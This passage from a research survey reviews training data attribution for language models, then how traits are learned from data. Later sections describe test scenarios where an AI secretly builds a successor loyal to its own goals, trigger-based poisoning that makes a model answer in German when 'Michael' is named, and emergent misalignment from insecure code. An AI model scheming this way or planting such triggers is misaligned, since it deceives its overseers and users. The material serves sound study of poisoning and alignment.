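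Influence fell to almost nothing when Grosse and colleagues reversed the order of the key phrases. A document count does not capture this order. But they could search only a fraction of the training data and may have missed more influential sequences.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (a different team from the Chang and colleagues who measured forgetting). They searched all 160 billion tokens used to train an 8-billion-parameter model and compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

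BM25 was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the right answer. The researchers measured this second effect by training the final model for one more step on each passage and recording the change in the answer's probability. This test somewhat favors TrackStar, because a single step from the final checkpoint is close to what a gradient score estimates. The test also doesn't show what the passage contributed when the model first trained on it. Many of the influential passages reinforced common names or typical answers to that kind of question without stating the fact. In larger models and after more training, influential passages were more likely to state the fact.

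### Removing the text and retraining

A stronger test begins with text that researchers know the model needed. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger and colleagues removed all the sentences they could find that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. If influence scores work, the sentences that score highest on these questions should be among those removed.

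For each question, a training sentence's score is its influence on the right answer minus its influence on a wrong one. The table gives the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the pattern or fact, using whichever approximation gave the highest share.

| What the researchers removed | Share of top ten carrying it |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there", as in "there are few cars" | 86% |
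| Certain questions with words such as "which" | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, in openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

These shares are far above chance, since the search covered about 5 million sentences. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. Most of the other high-scoring sentences in the grammar tests were indirectly related to the pattern.

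For facts, most of the top sentences named only one of the two entities. In the Wikipedia model, 19% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences named both entities and 66% named one. Some high-scoring sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these high scores to scaling gradients to the same magnitude. In a very short text, one name accounts for most of the gradient.

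The low shares for facts may understate how well the scores work. For entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, the researchers also removed sentences that named only one of the pair, but they counted a sentence as a success only if it named both. Some of the apparent mistakes could therefore be sentences that did help. The test also covers only 52 facts for one model and 261 for the other, because removing the text lowered accuracy on facts with enough support by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

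This experiment tests whether high-scoring sentences are relevant, but in a unit of exposure, a document with twice another's score should also contribute twice as much learning. A list of ten relevant sentences can't show whether the scores have that property.

### Changing one property of the corpus

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied what makes attribution fail by building a benchmark in which they could change one feature of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. Each fact appeared in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. They measured recall as the fraction of a fact's N documents that ranked among the N highest-scoring documents in the dataset.

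Scores became less reliable as the number of documents per fact rose. With 50 facts about functions, recall for TRAK, a gradient method that preceded TrackStar, fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50 documents per fact. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient methods never exceeded 0.35. Adding documents that resembled the test questions but contained no answers reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. The number of facts in the dataset mattered much less.

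Part of the problem is that a document's score averages over all its tokens, while only a few of them state the fact. The usual loss also gives those tokens little weight once the model has learned them. If p is the probability of the correct token, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). At a probability of 10%, the first factor is 0.9. At 99%, it is 0.01. The tokens that taught the model a fact can therefore have almost no gradient after it has learned the fact well.

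The original TracIn formula correctly gives a small weight to an exposure that comes when the model already gives the right token a 99% probability, because another exposure at that point would change the model very little. But when researchers compute every score from the final checkpoint, they wrongly give the same small weight to an exposure that came when the probability was only 10%.

Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradient instead and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one dataset with 50 documents per fact and misleading extra documents, these two changes raised the recall of plain gradient similarity from 0.01 to 1.00. Six methods gained between 35 and 72 percentage points each, averaged over all the datasets.

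They also tested the scores on an existing set of facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. With the usual loss, removing TRAK's top documents lowered accuracy by 8%, compared with 40% when TRAK used the log-odds. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. The corrected scores are much better at identifying documents that matter jointly. But they depart from the formula for a single training step, so they are harder to interpret as the amount each exposure taught the model.

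### Comparisons with word matching

BM25 did well on the benchmark by Yu and colleagues because every function had a distinctive name that appeared in both the questions and the relevant documents. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, BM25 found reflexives perfectly and matched the best gradient method on the questions with "which", but did worse on the other patterns and on facts. The facts comparison put BM25 at a disadvantage because it subtracted the score for a wrong statement, such as "Paris is in Germany", from the score for the correct one, "Paris is in France". "Paris" cancels out, so BM25 ends up searching for "France" alone. It improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement only.

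Even comparing the methods by their effect on the model has given opposite results. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, also trained a model for one more step on the passages each method ranked highest. In a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, a step on BM25's top ten changed the probability of a generated sentence by 57% on average, compared with 8.9% for TrackStar's top ten and 8.8% for ten random passages.

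Several differences could explain why TrackStar did so much worse here than in its developers' experiment. The queries were whole sentences written by the model, and these may share more wording with the training text than a short factual question does. Berdoz and colleagues counted falls in probability as well as rises, and left out TrackStar's correction for the wording of queries. They also had only 25 queries for this part of the study.

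Berdoz and colleagues reverse the usual calculation. Their method trains the model briefly on the output in question (the query), once to make it more likely and once to make it less likely, then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two versions. The dot product is the same in either order, so in the simplest case a step on the query changes the loss on a document by as much as a step on the document changes the loss on the query. For text generated in the style of various novels, the method's top ten passages changed the probability by 355%, against 103% for BM25. The researchers also retrained the model after removing top passages for four generated sentences, and removing their method's choices again had the largest effect. BM25 seems to work best when the relevant text contains distinctive words from the query, which is more often true of facts than of style.

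Gradient scores and word-overlap scores also measure different things. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The two kinds of score agreed little on how to rank the training data, and how much they agreed depended on the task. So if two methods find relevant documents equally well, that isn't evidence that they assign those documents similar amounts of influence. For compiling a document count, BM25 needs little compute and often works better than gradient methods, but its score doesn't estimate how much a model learned.

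### Scores from different points in training

An influence score also depends on the checkpoint used to compute it. When Garima and colleagues looked for mislabeled images, more deer and frogs had high scores at an early checkpoint, and more trucks did at a later one. They suggest the model learned to recognize these categories at different times. A score from the middle of training was closer to the total over all steps than a score from the end, when most gradients were small. Grosse and colleagues describe their estimates as local to the final weights and expect them to miss large reorganizations of the model during training.

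Forgetting is another problem for TracIn. In its idealized form, the scores of all training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss. If one document lowers the loss by 0.04 and later documents raise it by the same amount, the first keeps its positive score and the later ones get negative scores. A text that a model memorized early and then forgot, as in the Hubble timing runs, could therefore have a high TracIn score even though it had no lasting effect on the model.

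Other methods follow the effect of an exposure to the end of training. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, analyze a formula of this kind, which estimates what would happen if the run skipped z at one step and then continued exactly as before:

rise in loss on q ≈ η × (final gradient of q)ᵀ × M × (gradient of z when used)

M is the product of the matrices (I − ηH) for all later steps, where I is the identity matrix. It estimates how much of the original shift in the weights remains. In a model with one weight and ηH = 0.001, each step preserves 99.9% of the shift, so 37% remains after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. Real models have many directions with very different curvatures, so shifts decay at different rates. The sum of many such decays can look logarithmic, like the forgetting curves measured for inserted facts, although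 Deng and colleagues don't test this.

The usual version of the formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimizer that uses momentum and adjusts the step size for each weight. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and checked both versions against training reruns that skipped the example. The table gives the rank correlations between the estimated and measured effects, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

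| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimizer roughly doubled most of these correlations. The remaining error increased with the learning rate and the number of steps after the exposure. That is a serious limitation for pretraining, which combines high learning rates with very long runs. The peak rate in Speck and Shepard's small pretraining experiment was 0.0006, six times the highest GPT-2 rate in the table. The formula may not work for an early exposure in a full pretraining run, even if it works well at low learning rates.

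### Large gradients and lasting effects

The size of a gradient is even less informative than its dot product with a query. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, the two prose passages changed their batch's gradient by the same amount to within 0.14%, but neither left a detectable advantage at the end of training. The random characters changed the gradient by about 10% more than either passage did, but didn't move the final weights any farther.

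The distance between the weights of a model with a changed row and those of its unchanged twin grew from about 1.4 to 237 while the advantage on the inserted passage faded. Using weight movement as a unit would therefore make the single exposure seem more important over time. But the two models behaved much more alike than this distance suggests. When Speck and Shepard gradually blended one model's weights into the other's, the loss rose only 3% as much as when they blended models with different random starts.

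This doesn't directly refute TracIn or influence functions, which estimate a change in loss rather than a distance. But an influence score computed 50 steps after the exposure and one computed at the end of training would measure different things. Speck and Shepard conclude that researchers need to report when they measured an attribution figure.

### One copy out of a hundred

Suppose a model has trained on 100 copies of a text that answers a question, and its loss on that question follows the invented curve 5 × e^(−n/10), where n is the number of copies.

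| Change to the training data | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Remove one copy | 0.000024 |
| Remove one copy, multiplied by 100 | 0.0024 |
| Remove all 100 copies | 5.0 |

Removing one of the 100 copies has almost no effect, but removing all of them erases the fact. The effects of removing each copy alone add up to about 1/2,000 of the effect of removing them all. For the same reason, counterfactual memorization falls as the number of near-duplicates rises.

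An influence function has this problem by construction, because its score for a group is the sum of its members' scores. Garima and colleagues argue that TracIn handles copies better because it records how the loss fell during training. On the curve above, idealized TracIn would give the first copy a score of 0.48 and the last one 0.00002, and the scores would add up to the correct total of 5. But identical copies would score differently only because of the order in which they arrived. A developer couldn't use either method's scores to predict the effect of removing half the copies.

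The effects of single copies add up to their combined effect when each further copy has about the same effect, as in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues. The sum is inaccurate when the model has already learned most of what it can from the copies, which is also when someone trying to remove a fact would most need an accurate estimate.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples:

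effect of removing a group ≈ sum of single effects + ½ × sum over pairs of (uᵢᵀ × K × uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the estimated shift in the weights from removing example i, and K is the curvature of the query's loss. The pairs include each example with itself. The added term is usually positive when two examples shift the model in similar ways. For m identical copies, the first sum grows in proportion to m and the second in proportion to m², so removing many copies can do much more damage than the individual scores imply.

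The new formula predicted the results of retraining substantially better than the plain sum in all six combinations of small models and datasets that Heo and colleagues tested. They also used it to choose instruction data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random, while penalizing overlap between examples gave the best results on five of seven tasks. However, a correction based on pairs can't fully account for a fact that many examples support. Applied to the curve above, the same kind of approximation predicts that removing all 100 copies raises the loss by 0.014, which is about six times the first-order estimate but still far below the curve's rise of 5.

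A sum can also hide differences within a group. Ten documents with scores of zero have the same total as five with scores of 3 and five with scores of −3, but only the second group contains documents worth treating differently. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found that groups with more variation in their members' scores tended to have larger errors in the total. Sorting the members into clusters and adjusting the weight of each cluster improved the estimates. The method was tested only on small classifiers, and its estimates were compared with a response calculated near the final weights, not with the results of retraining. It may therefore not correct the errors that build up over a long training run.

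### Using attribution to choose what to count

These failures make gradient influence a poor replacement for a count, but it may help researchers decide what to count. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the distinctive value of gradient influence is explaining which properties of the data matter. A list of influential documents applies only to the run that produced it, and a model may have nothing more to learn from documents it learned from earlier. But if the listed documents share a property, researchers can look for that property in new data and test whether changing it has the expected effect.

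Coalson and colleagues (2025) studied toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxic outputs reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model's perplexity 21% worse. Many documents had high influence scores only because of common function words or a few unusual tokens in otherwise harmless text.

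Coalson and colleagues then looked for small clusters of high-scoring tokens and subtracted the influence of those tokens on non-toxic outputs. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, penalizing about 2% of the tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 while keeping fluency within the researchers' limits. In this case, token-level scores helped them find a better unit than the document.

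The same approach could help explain facts that document counts don't, such as the constellations that OLMo-7B identified correctly even though very few documents named both the star and its constellation. High-scoring pages that name only one of the two would suggest what other evidence the model used, and retraining without those pages would test this. Matlin and colleagues propose comparing any selection rule found this way, on new data, with methods that need less compute, and counting the compute used to find the rule. The toxicity study has not met that standard, because the researchers trained its larger models on the same text they had used to choose the tokens.

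## Dispositions learned from text that does not show them

A researcher counting the documents that teach a model a fact can reasonably start by searching for the two names the fact connects. There may be no suitable search terms for a disposition, such as a tendency to deceive users or a fondness for owls, because the text that teaches it may never mention it.

### Text about how AI systems behave

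The easier case is text that describes the behavior openly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to behave like the AI systems described in their training data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a shorter stage with better data and a renewed learning rate. They then told each model that it was an AI and had it choose between two actions in an invented scenario, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly building a successor loyal to the model's own goals.

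For each of 2,671 of these questions, they had other language models write about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the aligned choice, and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one. The documents ranged from research papers to movie plot summaries. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training (the later stages that turn a model into an assistant).

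| Change to the training data | Synthetic tokens | Questions with documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Text about AI removed | 0 | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Aligned documents in an extra final stage | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 40.1% |
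| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| Misaligned documents in an extra final stage | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 67.9% |

The main result, the fall from 45% to 9%, can't show which unit matters. Adding the aligned documents raised three things together: their number, from zero to several million; their token share, from zero to about 1%; and the number of distinct texts. Only one amount was tested, so there is also no curve to fit. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of documents would be enough at any scale, as it nearly was for Souly's planted gibberish. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) extends Souly's result to compassion for animals, but only by analogy and with the caveat that a general disposition may need more data.

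The later rows compare models that got the documents only in midtraining with models that got them throughout training. Both got the same half a billion tokens in midtraining, so they differ mainly in the 5 billion more tokens of the same kind that the second group got earlier. For misaligned documents, the misalignment rate fell from 67% to 51% with this extra text. A count in which every exposure adds to the behavior can't explain the drop. Neither can a time-weighted count, which can give early exposures a weight of zero but not a negative one. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. They trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

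They also compared different kinds of text about well-behaved AI systems, each making up 1% to 2% of midtraining. One set was 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. It did much worse than the scenario documents, despite having more tokens. Much of a novel is plot and scenery, so only a small part of the tokens may show how an AI behaves, like the 20 tokens that state the bridge's opening date. The scenario documents may also have done better because they resembled the test questions far more closely.

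### The same documents with different effects

Post-training weakened the effect without removing it. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned documents throughout made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without synthetic documents. Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout made them only 21% of the time, even though before post-training it had been slightly worse than the model without synthetic documents.

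OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a similar puzzle in a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 of the aligned documents and another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, then gave both the same training in reasoning. On the original multiple-choice questions, the version trained on aligned documents still did better, though by a smaller margin. On most tests of ordinary chat, the two versions scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a version trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable.

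OpenAI hypothesizes that this happens because both kinds of document make alignment a more prominent topic for the model. If so, the relevant category for the chat tests would be all documents about AI alignment, and counting only those in which the AI behaves well would miss half the relevant text. However, the post-training included no safety training, so the results may not carry over to a finished product.

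In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the number, share and variety of texts the same and changed only the timing. They inserted comments averaging 53 tokens into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. In each comment, an assistant reflects on the text in light of a written list of values. One 3-billion-parameter model got these comments throughout pretraining. Another got them only at the end, with the surrounding text as context that did not count toward the loss, so exactly the same tokens counted toward the loss for both models.

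After identical post-training, the model with early comments chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments. The model with late comments resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, at least as well. In a pair of smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, the gap on the dilemmas was about 4 points.

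This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues, who found a larger effect from late documents, but they found it in models without post-training. After post-training, with no system prompt, their model with aligned documents throughout made misaligned choices least often, at 13%, compared with 15% for the extra final stage and 24% for midtraining only. Early text may matter more for what survives later training, although their early version also had 11 times as much of it.

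The effect of fine-tuning examples can also depend on what the model trained on earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed such preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a love of American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transportation, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

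In a more realistic test, the researchers trained models on documents explaining a set of principles about self-preservation, then fine-tuned them on conversations that followed the principles. Training on the documents first reduced the number of conversations needed for a comparable drop in harmful behavior by a factor of 10 to 60. The number of examples needed to teach a disposition therefore also depends on the model's earlier training.

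### Number lists that carry a preference

In all these experiments, a reader could at least tell what the documents were about, but this is not true of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They removed any output that mentioned the animal, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it often named the teacher's.

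*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. But *Homeopathic Learning* reports the same kind of transfer when all the weights were trainable, although it later disappeared in six of nine runs. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) adds eight more tasks that transmit animal preferences, so the effect isn't limited to numbers.

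*Homeopathic Learning* instructed its teacher, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German. For the poisoned examples, this teacher wrote number lists in response to prompts that contained the name Michael. The same model without the instruction wrote clean lists for prompts with other names or none. No list contained a German word. The paper then tested the students on ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story, with and without the name.

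A student fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. A student fine-tuned on those lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The longer training doesn't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate never exceeded 4%.

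When they fixed the dataset at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero with no poisoned lists, 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and zero again when all of them were. (In a second set of runs, the rate at 30% was only 37%, and the peak came at 35%, so its exact height and position are uncertain.)

The effect also appears without a teacher model. Training on obsolete bird names can make a model answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Qwen3-8B did this in 8% of its answers to prompts with the name Michael after training on 600 such examples tied to that name. The rate rose to 72% when the training data also included 20,000 modern bird names under other users' names.

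### Why clean examples can help

The proposed explanation is that the poisoned lists are ambiguous. They all combine the task of continuing a list with the name Michael, so training on them alone can't determine which of the two goes with German. The clean lists have the same task without the name, and their author wasn't inclined toward German, so the name is the only remaining explanation for the German.

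The researchers express this as a regression with one coefficient for the task and one for the trigger. A penalty keeps both coefficients small, because fine-tuning tends to stay close to the original model. The task affects the whole prompt and response, and the trigger is only a single name, so a small coefficient on the task can have the same effect as a large one on the name. When the training data contains only poisoned lists, the penalty therefore favors the task coefficient. The test questions contain the name but no number lists, so whatever the student has learned to associate with the task does not show up in its answers.

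The formula for the fraction of the teacher's trait that appears when the prompt contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c are the strengths of the penalties on the task and the trigger, respectively, measured in examples. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with q = 1.

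| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Share poisoned | German answers, with trigger | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 100% | at most 4% | 0.03 |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0.4% | 0% | 0.21 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 18% | 0.25 |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 1.5% | 70% | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 72% | 0.76 |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 30% | 59% | 0.81 |

L gets the broad pattern right, though it doesn't predict the percentage. It also explains why the kind of clean data matters. If the added data shares nothing with the poisoned task, q is 0 and n_c drops out of the formula. In the experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions did reduce the rate to zero. With q = 1, the formula puts the peak for a fixed dataset near a half-and-half mixture. The observed peak, at about a third poisoned, would need a q of about 0.25.

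Measurements of the students' internal activations support the explanation. The researchers recorded how far the instruction to answer in German shifts the original model's activations, then looked for the same shift in the students. The student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone had moved about 14% of that distance for prompts with Michael and 7% for other names. A student trained on a mixture had moved about 82% for prompts with Michael. Training on the poisoned lists alone had therefore shifted the first student toward German, but too little to change the language of its answers.

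The formula fails in one important case, when a model trains only on poisoned examples. It implies that these can never teach much on their own, but the smaller Gemma 3 4B began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. With 200,000, it answered him in German every time.

No unit based only on the poisoned examples can predict these results, since the same 5,000 lists produced a rate of 0% or 72% depending on what accompanied them. Their share of tokens doesn't predict the results either, because a share of 100% had no effect. The number of poisoned lists also mattered, since Qwen3-8B needed about 500 of them with 100,000 clean lists. Repetition made little difference at a given number of exposures. When the proportion of clean lists was the same, 50,000 different poisoned lists used once produced about the same rate as 5,000 used ten times.

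Even the minimum of 500 poisoned lists depended on the batch size, which was 128. With batches of 64 or fewer, the model learned nothing from 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, although it trained for more steps. Doubling the clean lists to 200,000 while keeping 500 poisoned ones also nearly eliminated the effect. Clean data seems to help only while poisoned examples appear in most batches or are numerous overall.

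Clean data strengthens the disposition only if a trigger distinguishes the two kinds of example. When the researchers removed the names from every prompt, the German disappeared in all nine settings tested. In ordinary subliminal learning, which has no trigger, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost prevented the transfer. All the evidence that clean text can strengthen a language model's disposition comes from fine-tuning small models on specially constructed data, and nobody has tested the effect in pretraining.

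### Grammar learned from other grammar

A model can also learn a grammatical rule from indirect evidence in ordinary text, even if the training data contains few or no sentences of the kind used to test it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find out which other sentences help the model learn the rule.

The researchers trained five small models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on 15 grammatical patterns. Each test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. For example, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is correct, but the same sentence with "herself" is not. For each pattern, they ranked every training sentence by its influence on the model's preference for the correct version. They then used handwritten rules to set aside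 direct evidence, meaning sentences that contained the pattern, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest.

To check the ranking, they retrained the models without these sentences, training 270 models in total with different groups of sentences removed. For every pattern and every starting model, removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing the indirect evidence also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most distinctive words with the test. The loss was mostly in the pattern whose evidence was removed, with a median of 11.4 points for that pattern and 0.3 for the others.

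One influential sentence for the "themselves" example was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has a reflexive pronoun that refers to the subject, but it lacks the relative clause ("who left Victoria") that makes the test difficult. A count of sentences with the full pattern would leave it out. Across the 15 patterns, direct evidence made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences.

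Direct evidence may still be important. It was more common among the top-ranked sentences than in the whole corpus, and some sentences classed as indirect may contain the pattern in a form the rules missed. For the five patterns with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 direct sentences did less harm than removing the indirect ones, but the direct sentences were a random sample, while the indirect ones were the most influential available. The models had only 67 million parameters, and several of the largest losses were on patterns they had barely learned to begin with.

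### Scoring text against a trait

Each item in a grammar test pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, which gives an influence function a clear target. A trait such as malice can be expressed in many different wordings. If a researcher scores training examples by their influence on one malicious answer, the top results may share only its vocabulary.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a direction in the model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had found directions that track traits, so that a model's activations lie further along the "evil" direction when it gives malicious answers. If v is this direction and a(q) is the model's activation on a test prompt q, the score of a training example z is

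score(z) = (gradient of v · a(q))ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of z's loss)

This is the influence function with a different first term. It estimates how much training on z pushes the model toward the trait, whatever words the model uses to express it.

To test the score, Kowal and colleagues used four datasets that mixed ordinary examples with an equal number of harmful or faulty ones, such as bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect mathematics. Training on narrow data like this can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes malicious on unrelated subjects. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained. On all four datasets, removing examples ranked by Concept Influence reduced malicious answers more than removing those ranked by ordinary influence functions. They also trained on only the highest-ranked examples from the insecure-code dataset,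 which made the model's malice score roughly ten times as high as the score of about 1 out of 100 from training on the full dataset.

This is another case in which less text had more effect, since the programs left out seem to have weakened the trait.

A much faster method skips the gradients and measures how far each example's own activation lies along the direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. It worked well when the training examples resembled the test, as medical advice does, but sometimes failed completely on incorrect mathematics, which doesn't look malicious. It did best on a real collection of assistant conversations. A model trained on the 5% of conversations that scored safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and its malice score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. None of these methods is therefore reliably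 the best, even for a single trait.

### Scores for text that nobody can label

Number lists are the hardest test because reading them doesn't reveal the disposition. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried gradient methods on lists from teacher models with a favorite animal, using three models and three animals for each. They scored every token and every list, then trained separate student models on the highest-scoring tenth, the next tenth, and so on.

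EK-FAC, the approximation to influence functions described earlier, did best among the gradient methods. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning from a teacher with a preference for dogs, training on only the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC scored highest transmitted the preference as well as training on all of them. EK-FAC worked less well for elephants on the same model. Scores for whole lists were much less reliable than scores for individual tokens, and on Olmo 3 7B they were useless for every animal except dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

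Scoring tokens likely has this advantage because teachers with different favorite animals mostly choose the same numbers when they continue the same list. They differ only at a few tokens, which carry most of the signal. Selecting those tokens directly usually worked better than any gradient score, but it requires comparison teachers with other preferences, which someone investigating an unknown dataset wouldn't have.

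Tokens with higher scores did not always transmit more of the preference, as they should if the scores were a unit of exposure. In some settings, tokens with middling scores transmitted none of it, while those with the most negative scores transmitted it about as well as those with the most positive ones. The negative scores therefore identified tokens that mattered but gave the wrong direction for their effect. The scores also came from a model that already had the preference, so a developer couldn't have used them to decide whether the data was safe to train on.

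In mixtures like the German lists, the clean examples also contribute to the trait and, like the 100 copies in the earlier example, matter far more together than one at a time. In the regression formula, with 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the effects of removing each clean list alone add up to 0.009, but removing them all lowers L by 0.73. Scoring each list separately, even perfectly, would therefore make the clean data look almost irrelevant, although the behavior would not exist without it.
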